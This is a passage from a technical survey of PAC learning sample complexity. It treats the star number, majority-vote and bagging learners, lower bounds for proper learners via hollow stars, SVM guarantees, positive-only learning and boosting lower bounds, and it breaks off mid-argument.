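Now let up to d machines be faulty, so that the VC dimension is d. Suppose k = d/(2ε) machines make equal shares of the output and none is faulty. Whenever at least d machines are missing from the sample, a careless inspector blames d of them and so has an error of d/k = 2ε.

By the lemma with m = d, more than d machines are missing with probability above 1/2 whenever

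n < (d/(2ε)) × (ln(1/(2ε)) − 1 − √(2/d)).

For small ε this is of order (d/ε) log(1/ε), which matches the general upper bound for consistent learners. So no analysis can remove the logarithm from a bound that holds for all classes and all consistent learners.

The careful inspector again avoids it. A faulty machine that makes a share p of the products is missing from a sample of n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most 1/(en), to the expected error. With d faulty machines the expected error is at most d/(en), about twice the lower bound that holds for every learner. For d = 10 and 1,000 products, the bound is 0.37%. If 350 machines make equal shares of the products and none is faulty, about 20 of them are missing from a sample of 1,000, and the careless inspector's error is nearly always 2.9%.

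### The star number

The inspectors' problem arises in any class where many concepts each differ from the target at a single point. The star number s measures how many such concepts there can be. It is the largest number of points x₁, …, xₛ for which the class has concepts h₀, h₁, …, hₛ such that, among these points, each hᵢ with i ≥ 1 disagrees with h₀ only at xᵢ. If there is no largest number, s is infinite. The star number is never smaller than the VC dimension.

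In the factory, h₀ is the all-zero rule and s = 50, although the VC dimension is 1. Threshold rules on a line, which accept everything above some value, have s = 2, because moving the threshold can change exactly one point's label only if that point is the nearest one on its side of the threshold. Half-planes have infinite star number, because a straight line can separate any one of n points on a circle from the others, however large n is.

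Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, applied the coupon-collector argument to stars in general. The target is h₀, and up to about 1/ε points of the star have probability ε each. While any of them is missing, some consistent learner outputs the matching hᵢ and has error ε. Together with an upper bound from the same work, this shows that the number of examples with which every consistent learner succeeds is, up to constants, at least

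(1/ε) × (d + log min(s, 1/ε) + log(1/δ))

and at most

(1/ε) × (d log min(s/d, 1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

If s is finite, every consistent learner's error falls in proportion to 1/n for every distribution. If s is infinite, the best guarantee that covers all consistent learners falls only in proportion to (log n)/n.

A symmetry argument explains why a finite star number s helps. Draw n + 1 labelled examples and pick one of them at random as the test point. The test point is undecided if concepts that fit the other n examples still disagree about its label. Take a smallest subset of the n + 1 examples that rules out the same concepts as all of them. An undecided test point must belong to this subset, since otherwise the other examples would have settled its label. Hanneke and Liu Yang had shown that the subset never has more than s points, so the test point is undecided with probability at most s/(n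 + 1). A consistent learner errs only on undecided points, so its expected error is also at most s/(n + 1). For thresholds, s is 2, so the bound is 2/(n + 1).

The sharper upper bound comes from splitting the sample in two. After the first half, the undecided region has probability of order s/n, so the number of second-half examples inside it is of order s. By the classical guarantee applied to those examples, a consistent learner is wrong on a fraction of the region that is at most of order (d/s) log(s/d). Multiplying by the region's probability gives an error of at most order (d/n) log(s/d).

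No formula in d and s alone can close the gap between the two bounds, as two classes with VC dimension d and infinite star number show. The first allows any labels on d − 1 fixed points and at most one positive label among infinitely many others. Consistent learners for this class need only order (d + log(1/ε))/ε examples at constant δ, because the logarithm affects only the points outside the fixed set. The second class allows up to d positive labels anywhere, and the careless learner needs order (d/ε) log(1/ε) examples for it.

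Consistent learners can do well on ordinary data even when the star number is infinite. Hanneke recovers a theorem of Balcan and Long (2013) on half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin. For these half-spaces, every consistent learner matches the optimal rate up to a constant factor if the data follow a standard Gaussian or any distribution in a broader family of similar smooth ones.

### A random consistent learner on long sequences

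The logarithm can also depend on the length of what the learner must predict. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) studies learners that must reproduce a whole sequence of reasoning steps, like those a language model writes before its answer. One fixed rule produces each step from the text so far, and a single wrong step makes the whole sequence count as wrong. Li proves that, however long the sequences are, the best learner needs no more examples, up to a constant, than it would need to learn one step at a time.

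A consistent learner can do worse, as Li shows in a special case where each example is a list of items with all their labels, and a prediction is correct only if every label in the list is right. In the factory example, this means each example is now a batch of products.

Suppose there are eight machines, numbered in binary from 000 to 111, and we know that at most one is faulty. Test batches come in three kinds. The first kind holds one product from each machine whose first digit is 1, and the second and third kinds do the same for the second and third digits. In fact, none of the machines is faulty, so every batch is sound. The first time each kind of batch appears, it clears half of the machines still under suspicion.

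If u kinds of batch are missing from the sample, 2ᵘ machines remain under suspicion, and half of them belong to any particular missing kind. A learner that picks uniformly at random among the 2ᵘ + 1 rules that fit therefore mislabels a batch of that kind with probability

2ᵘ⁻¹/(2ᵘ + 1) ≥ 1/3.

With 2^q machines there are q kinds of batch, each 2^(q−1) products long, so q can be as large as log₂ T, rounded down, if T is the greatest length allowed. Li takes d separate groups of machines, each with at most one faulty member. The class has VC dimension d, but there are dq kinds of rare batch. These share a total probability of 8ε, and a harmless batch takes the rest. From here the calculation is much like the one from 1989, with dq rare points in place of d − 1. The random learner has error above ε with probability at least 1/7 whenever

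n ≤ dq/(32ε).

For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, 3,125 examples are too few for lists of up to 1,024 items, and 6,250 are too few for lists of up to about a million. Earlier guarantees for learners that output a consistent rule also grew with log T, and Li's example shows that this growth isn't always a weakness of the proofs. The random learner in this example is natural, unlike the careless inspector, who deliberately blames missing machines.

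### Majority votes that remove the logarithm

In the factory example, choosing a better rule among the consistent ones was enough to avoid the extra logarithmic factor in the sample size. For some classes, every learner that must output a concept from the class needs that factor, so a general method must be able to output classifiers outside the class. The known methods train several consistent classifiers on different parts of the data and combine them by voting.

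Suppose that three careless inspectors each receive 100 products, and each blames a machine chosen at random from those missing in their own sample. These accusations are nearly all false, but a majority vote blames a machine only if two inspectors pick the same one, which happens with probability about 0.06. A single careless inspector with all 300 products fails with probability 0.85.

But splitting the data can make failure more likely. With about 770 products in total, the single inspector fails with probability 0.01, while the vote fails with probability about 0.05. The theorems about voting guarantee the best order of growth but don't determine the constant.

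In 2015, Hans Simon proposed a vote among classifiers trained on separate blocks of data, which reduced the logarithm to a function that grows extremely slowly. The learner in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* removed the logarithm by letting the training sets overlap. It keeps about a quarter of the data as a core and splits the rest into three blocks. It then calls itself on the core three times, each time adding a different pair of blocks to every training set. When the core has at most three examples, the learner trains a consistent classifier on those examples and all the blocks added so far. All the resulting classifiers then vote. With 4,096 examples, there are 729 classifiers, each trained on about two thirds of the data.

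The proof compares one of the three runs with a classifier from another. Let h be the vote from the run that never used block B, let b be the size of B, and let r be the error of h. About rb points of B fall in the region where h is wrong. A classifier g from either of the other runs fits all of B, so it is right at those points. By the classical guarantee applied inside the region, g is wrong on at most a fraction of order (d/(rb)) log(rb/d) of it. So h and g are both wrong with probability of order

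r × (d/(rb)) log(rb/d) = (d/b) log(rb/d).

By induction, r is of order d/b, so the logarithm is a constant. (The full proof also keeps track of δ.) Wherever the overall vote is wrong, both members of a random pair of this kind are wrong with probability at least 1/12, so the error of the vote is at most 12 times the average probability that both members of such a pair are wrong.

Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, showed that bagging, a standard method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, does equally well. It trains each classifier on a random resample of the data, and a logarithmic number of resamples is enough. In June 2026, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the same for the simplest majority vote, which splits the data into three equal blocks and trains one consistent classifier on each. A 2024 analysis had shown that this method's average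 error is optimal and had conjectured the full result.

| Learner | Number of classifiers that vote | Examples each classifier uses |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping training sets | about n^0.79 | about 2n/3 |
| Bagging | order log(n/δ) | a constant fraction of n |
| Majority of three | 3 | n/3 |

The new proof shows why the logarithm disappears. Let m = n/3, and let p(x) be the probability that a classifier trained on m random examples is wrong at the point x. Classifiers trained on separate blocks of examples are independent, so any two are both wrong at x with probability p(x)². The majority vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, so its expected error is at most 3 E[p(X)²] for a random point X.

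Few points can have a large p(x). Let G be the set of points where p(x) > a, and let β be its probability. On average the classifier is wrong on more than a fraction a of G, so with probability at least a/2 it is wrong on more than a fraction a/2. But the block has about βm examples in G and the classifier fits all of them, which makes such a large error very unlikely once βm is well above (d/a) log(1/a). From this Rawal and Zhivotovskiy obtain

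Pr[p(X) > a] ≤ (160/(am)) × (d ln(e/a) + 1).

The expectation of p(X)² is the integral of 2a × Pr[p(X) > a] over a from 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound on Pr[p(X) > a], and the integral is at most 320(2d + 1)/m. The expected error of the vote is therefore at most 2,880(2d + 1)/n, with no logarithm. For a single classifier, the expected error is the integral of Pr[p(X) > a] without the factor a, so the 1/a remains and the resulting bound grows with the logarithm of m. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy apply a similar argument to higher powers of the overlap to turn the bound on the average into one that holds with probability 1 − δ.

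*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* proves its guarantee with a constant of 1,800, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's guarantee has a constant of 10 million. For the clinic with d = 101 and ε = δ = 0.01, the first requires about 19.5 million patients and the second over 100 billion, while the classical guarantee requires 836,000. If we ignore the confidence terms, the first requires fewer examples than the classical guarantee only when ε is below about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁷. The votes very likely need far fewer examples than these worst-case formulas give, but the formulas establish only how the number of examples grows.

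*The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) reaches the optimal order for the average error by a different method. Its learner is a randomised vote of five classifiers, each a majority vote of three. The proof bounds how much information the learner's mistakes carry about which examples it trained on.

The results above concern the realizable case. In the agnostic case, a learner that outputs the concept with the fewest training errors already has the optimal sample complexity, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts.

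### Extra examples that make voting worse

The votes work because classifiers trained on different random data rarely make the same mistake. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, tested how much the votes depend on that randomness. In their model, an adversary who knows the target and the distribution sees n random examples and then adds more of its own choice. Every added example is correctly labeled, and the learner's error is still measured on the original distribution.

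Consistent learners keep their error guarantee of order (d/n) log(n/d), however many examples the adversary adds. A concept that fits the whole data set also fits the n random examples, so the usual analysis applies.

Majority votes can lose their advantage when an adversary can add examples to the sample. The hard case has on the order of n/log(n/d) equally likely points, so with probability at least 1/2 the sample misses at least d of them. A concept may label d of these points 1, and the target labels everything 0. For every set of d points, the domain also contains a marker point that has probability zero and that every concept labels 0. The adversary finds d missing points and adds copies of the marker for that set to the sample.

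Larsen and colleagues pair this with a contrived but consistent way of training each classifier. If the training set contains the marker for T and no point of T, the classifier labels all of T with 1. Every classifier that receives the marker makes the same d mistakes, so the majority makes them too. The majority's error is of order (d/n) log(n/d), the same as for a single bad consistent learner. If each classifier uses t examples, 2n/t added examples are enough, which is six when t = n/3. The majority fails in the same way, in a slightly larger class, when each classifier is chosen at random from the concepts that fit its data, so the failure doesn't depend on the contrived rule.

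The one-inclusion graph algorithm, which gives the d/n upper bound on expected error, can fail much more badly. It lists every labelling that the class allows on the sample plus the new point, and links two labellings if they differ at exactly one point. It then directs each link towards one of its ends, so that no labelling has many links pointing away from it. If two labellings fit the sample and differ only at the new point, the algorithm predicts the label given by the one their link points to.

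In a class much like the factory's, the all-zero labelling has a link for every point in the sample, and at most one of these links may lead away from it. The new point's link therefore almost always leads to the correct label 0. For each sampled point, the adversary can add one example that makes the point's single-point rule differ from the all-zero rule in two places, which removes the point's link. Only the new point's link is left, and the algorithm may direct it either way. If it chooses at random, its expected error is at least 1/4, with n added examples and a class of VC dimension 1.

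The adversary is powerful because it sees the sample before choosing its examples. If it must choose them in advance, the one-inclusion graph algorithm keeps its guarantee of d/(n + 1). When the adversary sees the sample, nobody knows whether any learner can reach order d/n. The constructions rule out particular algorithms, and in each construction a simple majority vote over all concepts in the class makes no mistakes.

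## Learners that must answer from within the class

The careful inspector in the factory avoided the extra logarithmic factor by blaming no machine until it had produced a defect. This works only because the class contains the all-zero rule. Without that rule, even the best proper learner needs more examples by that factor.

### When the learner must name a point

Suppose we know that exactly one of the 50 machines is faulty, so the class consists of the 50 single-point rules. The faulty machine is switched off. Each of the other 49 makes 1.1% of the output, and workers make the rest by hand, so every product in the sample is sound. A proper learner must still name one machine as faulty. If it names a running machine, its error is 1.1%, above ε = 0.01, so it has to name the idle one.

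If the idle machine is chosen at random, nothing in the sample distinguishes it from the running machines that haven't appeared in it, so no proper learner can do better than the inspector who chose at random among the rules that fit the sample. The chance of failure is again about 0.23 with 409 products, and it doesn't fall to 0.01 until there are about 705.

An inspector who is allowed to answer "no machine is faulty" needs at most 459 products, whatever the target and the distribution. In this factory, the inspector can give that answer without any data and have zero error.

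### Hollow stars and the dual Helly number

Bousquet and colleagues identified the feature of a class that causes this. A hollow star set is a finite list of labelled points that no concept in the class fits, although some concept fits if any single label is changed. In the factory, the 50 machines with the label "sound" form a hollow star. No rule in the class agrees with all 50 labels, but the rule that blames machine 7, for example, disagrees only at machine 7. The star number describes the same pattern, except that some concept in the class also fits the original labels.

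Adding the all-zero rule to the class means that a rule now fits the centre of the star, so the star is no longer hollow. The largest hollow star then has only two points, such as two machines both labelled "faulty". For intervals, the largest hollow star has three points. If seeds germinate at 10° and 30° but not at 20°, no interval fits the results, but an interval fits if any one of them is changed.

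The dual Helly number is the smallest k such that every set of labelled points that no concept fits contains k or fewer points that no concept fits. The name comes from Helly's theorem of 1923, by which any finite collection of convex sets in n-dimensional space with no common point contains n + 1 or fewer sets with no common point. The learning version replaces each convex set with the set of concepts that fit one labelled point. These sets have no concept in common exactly when no concept fits all the points.

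A smallest contradictory list is always a hollow star. If we drop one of its points, some concept fits the rest, and that concept must get the dropped point wrong. So when the dual Helly number is finite, it equals the size of the largest hollow star. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021) recounts that researchers already knew this quantity as the strong consistency dimension in learning from queries and as the co-VC dimension in distributed learning.

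### The lower bound for every proper learner

Take a hollow star with points x₁, …, xₖ, where k ≥ 128, and let hᵢ be a concept that disagrees with the star's labels only at xᵢ. Let ε be at most 1/k. Pick an index j at random from 2 to k and make hⱼ the target. The distribution is

P(xⱼ) = 0, and P(xᵢ) = ε/(1 − ε) for every other i ≥ 2.

The remaining probability, which is also more than ε, goes to the anchor point x₁.

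The target differs from the star's labels only at xⱼ, which never appears in the sample, so the sample shows the star's labels whatever j is. The learner must output a concept from the class, and no concept in the class matches the whole star, so the output disagrees with the star somewhere. If it disagrees at any point other than xⱼ, its error is above ε, so the learner can succeed only by identifying xⱼ.

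Suppose the sample size satisfies

n < (1/8) × ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(k − 2).

There are k − 2 rare points, and the expected number of rare draws is below (k − 2) ln(k − 2)/8. By Markov's inequality, the actual number is at most four times its mean with probability at least 3/4, and is then less than (k − 2) ln(k − 2)/2.

The coupon-collector lemma, with one item allowed to be missing, then shows that at least two rare points are still missing with probability above 1/2 unless there are at least (k − 2)(ln(k − 2) − 1 − √2) draws. This number is at least half of (k − 2) ln(k − 2) only when k is about 128 or more, which explains the condition on k.

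Given such a sample, the omitted point is equally likely to be any of the unseen candidates, so the learner's choice is wrong with probability at least 1/2. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a failure probability of at least

3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/16.

At least one fixed j is as bad as the average, so the same holds for some fixed target and distribution. (Two missing rare points and the omitted point make three candidates, so the last factor could be 2/3, which would raise the total to 1/4.)

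For small ε, a proper learner therefore needs at least order (1/ε) log k examples, in addition to the d/ε + (1/ε) log(1/δ) that every learner needs. If a class has hollow stars of unbounded size, setting ε = 1/k for each one gives a lower bound of order (1/ε) log(1/ε) along a sequence of ε tending to zero.

The constant in the lower bound is far from tight. For k = 128 and ε = 1/128, the argument applies only to samples of up to 76 points, but the true failure probability stays above 3/16 until the sample has about 700 points. Markov's inequality alone loses a factor of four, and a Chernoff bound would recover most of that.

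### Several omitted points

In this bound the logarithm doesn't multiply the VC dimension. To make it do so, Bousquet and colleagues use a class in which the learner must name r = d − 1 points instead of one. In factory terms, exactly r machines in a group are faulty, and all of them are idle. (The full class has several groups of different sizes, which brings the VC dimension to d.)

The set of idle machines is a random subset of size r. Another w machines are running, each with a share 4ε/r of the output, where w is at least 126r and at most r/(4ε). The sample size satisfies

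n < (r/(32eε)) × ln(w/r).

By a Chernoff bound, the sample contains fewer than (w/2) ln(w/r) machine-made products with probability at least 1/2. In that case, the coupon-collector lemma, now with r items allowed to be missing, shows that more than r running machines are unseen with probability above 1/2. Together with the r faulty machines, more than 2r are then unseen, and the faulty ones are a uniformly random subset of these.

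The learner names r machines, and on average more than half are running. The number running behaves like a count in draws without replacement, because the r faulty machines are all different. Hoeffding showed in 1963 that the usual Chernoff bounds also hold for such draws. So the learner names more than r/4 running machines with probability at least 1 − e^(−r/16), which is at least 1/17 even when r = 1. Each running machine it names adds 4ε/r to the error, so the total error exceeds ε. The overall failure probability is at least 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/17 = 1/68, which exceeds any δ up to 1/100.

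With w = r/(4ε), the bound becomes

((d − 1)/(32eε)) × ln(1/(4ε)).

This bound has the same order as the general guarantee for consistent learners, so for this class no proper learner improves on an arbitrary consistent one by more than a constant factor. But the bound's constant is so small that Devroye and Lugosi's bound of (d − 1)/(12ε), which applies to all learners, is larger until ε falls below about 0.00018.

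*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* uses its reduction to ordinary learning to show that the logarithm also appears in the lower bound for proper learners that must withstand a shift in the data.

### A random distribution in place of random labels

The basic proof fixes the distribution and hides the labels. Here every sample has the same labels whatever the target, so the learner learns nothing from them. The hidden information is which points the distribution leaves out. A learner that knew the distribution could name an omitted point and have no error. In the basic proof, as Golovnev and colleagues pointed out, knowing the distribution does not help. Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2025) showed more generally, in *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data*, that a learner that knows the distribution of unlabelled points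 always has an optimal proper rule.

The lower bound also disappears if the learner may answer from outside the class, because the star's own labels are then a perfect answer on every one of these hard instances. A majority vote can give that answer without knowing it in advance. If three classifiers each single out a different machine, their majority vote singles out none, so the vote that Rawal and Zhivotovskiy analysed can easily fall outside the class. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) noticed a similar limitation in an earlier proof about unlabelled data, where the target labelled almost every point 1 but the learner was not allowed to return the rule that labels every point 1.

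The extra logarithm therefore comes from requiring the learner to answer from within the class, not from a lack of information in the sample. Someone who only wants good predictions can drop that requirement and avoid the extra examples. The logarithm matters to someone who needs a single half-space or a short formula, for instance because people must be able to read the rule.

Proper learners pay a similar price when no concept fits the labels perfectly. The concept with the fewest training errors is optimal in the agnostic case if the guarantee must cover every level of noise. But Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, showed that neither this learner nor any other proper one is optimal when the error τ of the best concept is small. For every proper learner, there is a distribution on which its error is at least

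τ + order √(τ d ln(1/τ)/n)

with probability at least 1/16, provided that τ is at least of order (d/n) ln(n/d) and below a constant. They also built an improper learner that removes the factor ln(1/τ) from inside the root for nearly all values of τ.

The hard class is defined on about d/τ points, and each concept labels exactly d of them 0, although the true label is 1 everywhere. The learner must therefore mislabel d points, and its error is smallest if it picks the least probable ones. A randomly chosen d of the points are each slightly less probable than the rest, and the learner can look for them only by counting how often each point appears. With so many points, some of the more probable ones appear unusually rarely by chance. If the gap in probability is small enough, at least a constant fraction of the points the learner picks are more probable ones, and each of these adds about the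 size of the gap to the error.

Restricting the output can also lead to more mistakes in online learning, where a learner predicts one label at a time and then finds out whether it was right. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) shows that, over T rounds, proper learners that may randomise must sometimes make more mistakes than improper ones by a factor of order log T, but never need to exceed that order. For learners that receive quantum examples, *Quantum Coupon Collector* (2020) found that the simplest hard class no longer separates proper from improper learning, and *Proper vs Improper Quantum PAC learning* (2024) restored the separation with a padded version of that class.

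### Classes where a proper learner loses nothing

If the dual Helly number k is finite, some proper learner avoids the log(1/ε) factor. Bousquet and colleagues modify the overlapping majority vote so that its output lies in the class. Their learner trains k + 1 classifiers and outputs a concept that matches the majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of the classifiers disagree with it.

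Some concept in the class always fits the majority's labels on those points. If none did, there would be a set of k or fewer of the points whose majority labels no concept in the class fits. But fewer than a fraction 1/k of the classifiers disagree with the majority on each point, so at least one classifier agrees with the majority on the whole set. That classifier belongs to the class, which contradicts the assumption.

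With k + 1 classifiers, the output follows the majority wherever at most one dissents. It can therefore be wrong only at points where at least two classifiers are wrong, and the usual argument for overlapping votes shows that any two are rarely wrong together. Adding up all the pairs gives a sample complexity of at most order

(k²/ε) × (d log k + log(1/δ)).

Half-spaces in v dimensions are the most important example. In the plane, three positive points with a negative point inside their triangle form a hollow star, because a line can separate the labels after any one label changes. In general, every finite sample that no half-space fits contains a subset of at most v + 2 points that no half-space fits. The argument from hollow stars therefore gives at most an extra factor of log(v + 2) in the lower bound, and learners that must output a half-space do not actually need that extra data.

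The support vector machine (SVM) is a proper learner that chooses the separating plane farthest from the nearest points on either side. At most v + 1 sample points determine this plane, and deleting any of the others leaves it unchanged. The SVM can therefore be wrong about a held-out point only if that point is one of the at most v + 1 that determine the plane for all m + 1 points, so the symmetry argument used for the star number bounds its expected error by (v + 1)/(m + 1). Chervonenkis dated this result to 1966, but whether the SVM's error also has the optimal order with probability 1 − δ remained open until 2020, when Bousquet and colleagues proved that it does.

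Their proof divides the m examples into 2(v + 1) blocks. The points that determine the plane lie in at most v + 1 of them, so some half of the blocks contains them all. Training on that half alone would give the same plane, and the plane is also right about every point in the other half. For any one choice of blocks fixed in advance, a plane with error above ε is unlikely to be right about so many fresh points. There are fewer than 4^(v+1) choices, whatever the sample size, so adding up their probabilities introduces no logarithm of m. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below

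(2/(m − 2(v + 1))) × ((v + 1) ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

For half-spaces in 100 dimensions, which have d = 101, this guarantees an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence from about 29,100 examples. The general guarantee for consistent learners requires 836,000, and the highest of the lower bounds above is 833. The SVM result requires that some plane separates the two groups of points perfectly, but it doesn't depend on how wide the gap between them is.

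| Class | VC dimension | Largest hollow star | Can a proper learner avoid the logarithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point rules on k points | 1 | k | no |
| The same rules and the all-zero rule | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Single-point rules on all whole numbers | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Intervals | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Half-spaces in v dimensions | v + 1 | v + 2 | yes |

The third row may be surprising, since its class also lacks the all-zero rule. If the sample has no positive example, the learner guesses that the positive number is the whole number just after the largest one it has seen. When one of n + 1 random numbers is held out and the learner sees the rest, it can be wrong about the held-out number only if that number is the only positive example or, when there are no positive examples, the single largest. At most one of the n + 1 numbers meets this condition, so by symmetry the expected error is at most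 1/(n + 1). On k points, this method fails once the last point has appeared, because there is no next one to guess.

The class in the third row also has an infinite dual Helly number, because no function in the class labels every whole number zero, but for any finite set of whole numbers, some function in the class labels them all zero. Bousquet and colleagues leave open whether the size of the largest hollow star determines, for every class, how many examples a proper learner needs.

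### Learning from positive examples alone

In ordinary learning with two labels, requiring the learner to answer from within the class increases the data needed by at most a logarithmic factor. When the sample contains only positive examples, the same requirement can make learning impossible. Such samples can come from medical records, which list confirmed cases of a disease but rarely show that someone doesn't have it. The learner sees only random positive points, but its error still includes mistakes on negative ones.

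Suppose an inspector sees only defective products and knows that the faulty machines are either 1 and 2 or 1 and 3. The faulty machines are actually 1 and 2, but machine 2 is idle, and machines 1 and 3 each make half of the output. Every product the inspector sees therefore comes from machine 1. A proper learner must choose one of the two pairs, and choosing 1 and 3 gives an error of 1/2. Swapping the roles of machines 2 and 3 produces the same data, so in at least one of the two cases any proper learner has this error with probability at least 1/2, however many products it sees. An improper learner can output machine 1 alone, which gives zero error in both cases.

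In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) showed that a proper learner can learn a class in this setting exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and satisfies a condition called uniform exterior separability. The condition requires that for every η > 0 there is a number M such that, for any set of positive points contained in some concept, one can list M concepts that all contain the set. Each point that the set doesn't force to be positive must lie in at most a fraction η of the listed concepts. The learner picks one of these concepts at random, so it wrongly includes any given negative point with probability at most η. In the example with two rules, machine 3 lies in half of the possible answers, so the condition fails for η below 1/2.

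This result refuted a 1987 conjecture by Natarajan, which implied that a class must contain the intersections of its concepts to be learnable in this way. The counterexample is the class containing {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i} for every i ≥ 3. If the sample contains many 1s and many 2s but nothing else, the safe answer would be {1, 2}, which is not in the class. The learner can instead choose i at random from N possibilities and answer {1, 2, i}, with expected error at most 1/N on negative points.

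A deterministic learner can also learn this class, by using the number of 1s in the sample as i. That number varies enough from sample to sample that no particular i is likely. However, Ben-David and colleagues give another class that a randomised proper learner can learn and no deterministic proper learner can. They also found a class that a deterministic proper learner can learn, but only if it sometimes leaves out a positive example it has seen.

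Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (November 2026) proved in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, cannot always settle whether a deterministic proper learner exists. Their example has an infinite set A and a separate sequence of marker points. Each concept is either a single point or A together with one marker. After seeing two different points of A, a learner must include a marker or miss most of what it has seen. A randomised learner chooses the marker at random, while a deterministic one must vary its choice with the sample.

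If A is large enough, no deterministic learner can do this. An infinite version of Ramsey's theorem shows that, for each sample size, A has an infinite subset on which the learner treats all samples without repeats alike. Either it always outputs a single point, which misses most of the positive examples, or it always includes the same marker. In the second case, it fails when the target has a different marker and the distribution puts substantial probability on the learner's marker. For smaller sets A, a deterministic learner exists, and for some sizes in between, the axioms of set theory don't settle whether one does.

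The argument works only for sets A larger than any set obtained from the real numbers by taking the power set finitely many times. On a countable domain, a deterministic proper learner exists exactly when the class meets both earlier conditions and, for each point that some concept contains, includes the intersection of all concepts containing that point.

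## Boosting: random hypothesis sets and a weak learner that exploits unseen points

The learners so far chose a rule from the concept class or took a vote among rules that each fit their training data. Boosting instead combines hundreds of rules that are each only slightly better than guessing. The combination can fit far more complicated labellings than any single rule can, so boosting can need many more examples than the VC dimension of the rules suggests.

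### Weak learners, AdaBoost and margins

Here the labels are 1 and −1, so that votes can be added. A weak learner with advantage γ is an algorithm that, for every target and every distribution, outputs a rule with error at most 1/2 − γ with at least some fixed probability. With γ = 0.1, such a rule is right at least 60% of the time. The rules come from a hypothesis set H, and d is now the VC dimension of H. The target may lie outside H.

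Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked in the late 1980s whether a weak learner can always be turned into one with arbitrarily small error. Robert Schapire proved that it can, and in 1997 Yoav Freund and Schapire published AdaBoost, which became the standard method. AdaBoost starts by giving each of the n examples the weight 1/n. In round t it passes the weighted sample to the weak learner, receives a rule hₜ, and computes the rule's weighted error eₜ. The rule's vote is

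αₜ = ½ ln((1 − eₜ)/eₜ).

AdaBoost then multiplies the weight of each example that hₜ got wrong by e^(αₜ) and the weight of every other example by e^(−αₜ), and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The final classifier outputs the sign of the sum of αₜhₜ(x) over all rounds.

If the first rule is wrong on 3 of 10 examples, its vote is about 0.42. After the update, each of those 3 examples has weight 1/6 and each of the other 7 has weight 1/14. The 3 examples carry half the total weight, so the same rule would do no better than a coin toss in the next round, and the weak learner has to find a different one.

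The margin of an example is the total vote of the rules that label it correctly minus the total vote of the others, after rescaling the votes to add up to 1. A margin of 1 means that all the rules are right, and a negative margin means that the classifier is wrong. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, shows that after ln(n)/γ² rounds every training example has a margin above γ/2. For n = 10,000 and γ = 0.1, 922 rounds are enough.

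To show that a weak learner exists for some target, it is enough to find one vote over H with a margin of at least 2γ on every point. The average margin of this vote is then at least 2γ under any distribution. At least one rule in the vote must do as well as the average, so that rule has error at most 1/2 − γ.

### Drawing the hypothesis set at random

Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, determined how many examples it takes to turn a weak learner into a strong one. Up to a constant factor, the number is

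d/(εγ²) + (1/ε) log(1/δ).

The lower bound proof requires a hypothesis set H of VC dimension d with which a weak learner can handle nearly arbitrary labels on about d/γ² points. H shatters at most d points, so the set of targets must be much richer than H.

A random H has this property. Suppose a fair coin toss decides a rule's label on each of u points. An advantage of at least 0.1 means matching a fixed labelling on at least 60% of equally weighted points. The rule does this with probability about 3% on 100 points and about 4 in 100,000 on 400 points. In general the chance is exponentially small in γ²u, so a set whose size is exponential in γ²u probably contains a suitable rule. Shattering d points takes 2ᵈ rules, so the VC dimension of H is at most log₂|H|, which is of order γ²u. Therefore u can be of order d/γ² while the VC dimension stays at most d.

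A weak learner must work under every weighting of the points, and there are infinitely many. Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019), in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*, handled this by running a variant of AdaBoost inside the proof. They draw a fresh batch of random rules for each of about ln(u)/γ² rounds, and each batch is very likely to contain a rule with the required advantage under the current weights. The final vote has a large margin on every point, so some rule in H has the required advantage under every distribution. The extra batches add only a small logarithmic term to log|H|. Larsen and Ritzert keep that term below order d by assuming γ > 2⁻ᵈ.

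For any given labelling, the random H succeeds with probability at least 1/2. Averaging over labellings, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, then shows that some fixed H succeeds for at least half of the 2ᵘ labellings. Larsen and Ritzert take these labellings as their concept class C.

### Counting bits instead of coins

The hard distribution gives an anchor point probability 1 − (u − 1)/(4n) and each of the other u − 1 points probability 1/(4n). A sample of n examples contains (u − 1)/4 draws of these rare points on average, so it includes about a quarter of them or fewer. The target is a random member of C.

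In the basic proof, the label of every unseen point was a fair coin toss, independent of the sample. That can fail here, because C may lack up to half of the labellings and we don't know which. For example, C might contain only the labellings that give the seventh point the label 1, so the learner would know that label without seeing the point. Or C might contain only the labellings with an even number of 1s, so any u − 1 labels would determine the last one. Neither would help the learner much, but a point-by-point proof would have to handle every possible C.

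Entropy measures the total uncertainty without regard to how it is spread over the points. A target drawn uniformly from K possibilities has an entropy of log₂ K bits. The target here starts with at least u − 1 bits, so losing half of the labellings costs one bit in total. Each different point in the sample reveals at most one more bit. Larsen and Ritzert allow for u/3 different points, a number that the sample exceeds only with exponentially small probability, and conclude that the sample reveals at most u/2 − 1 bits on average. At least

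u − 1 − (u/2 − 1) = u/2

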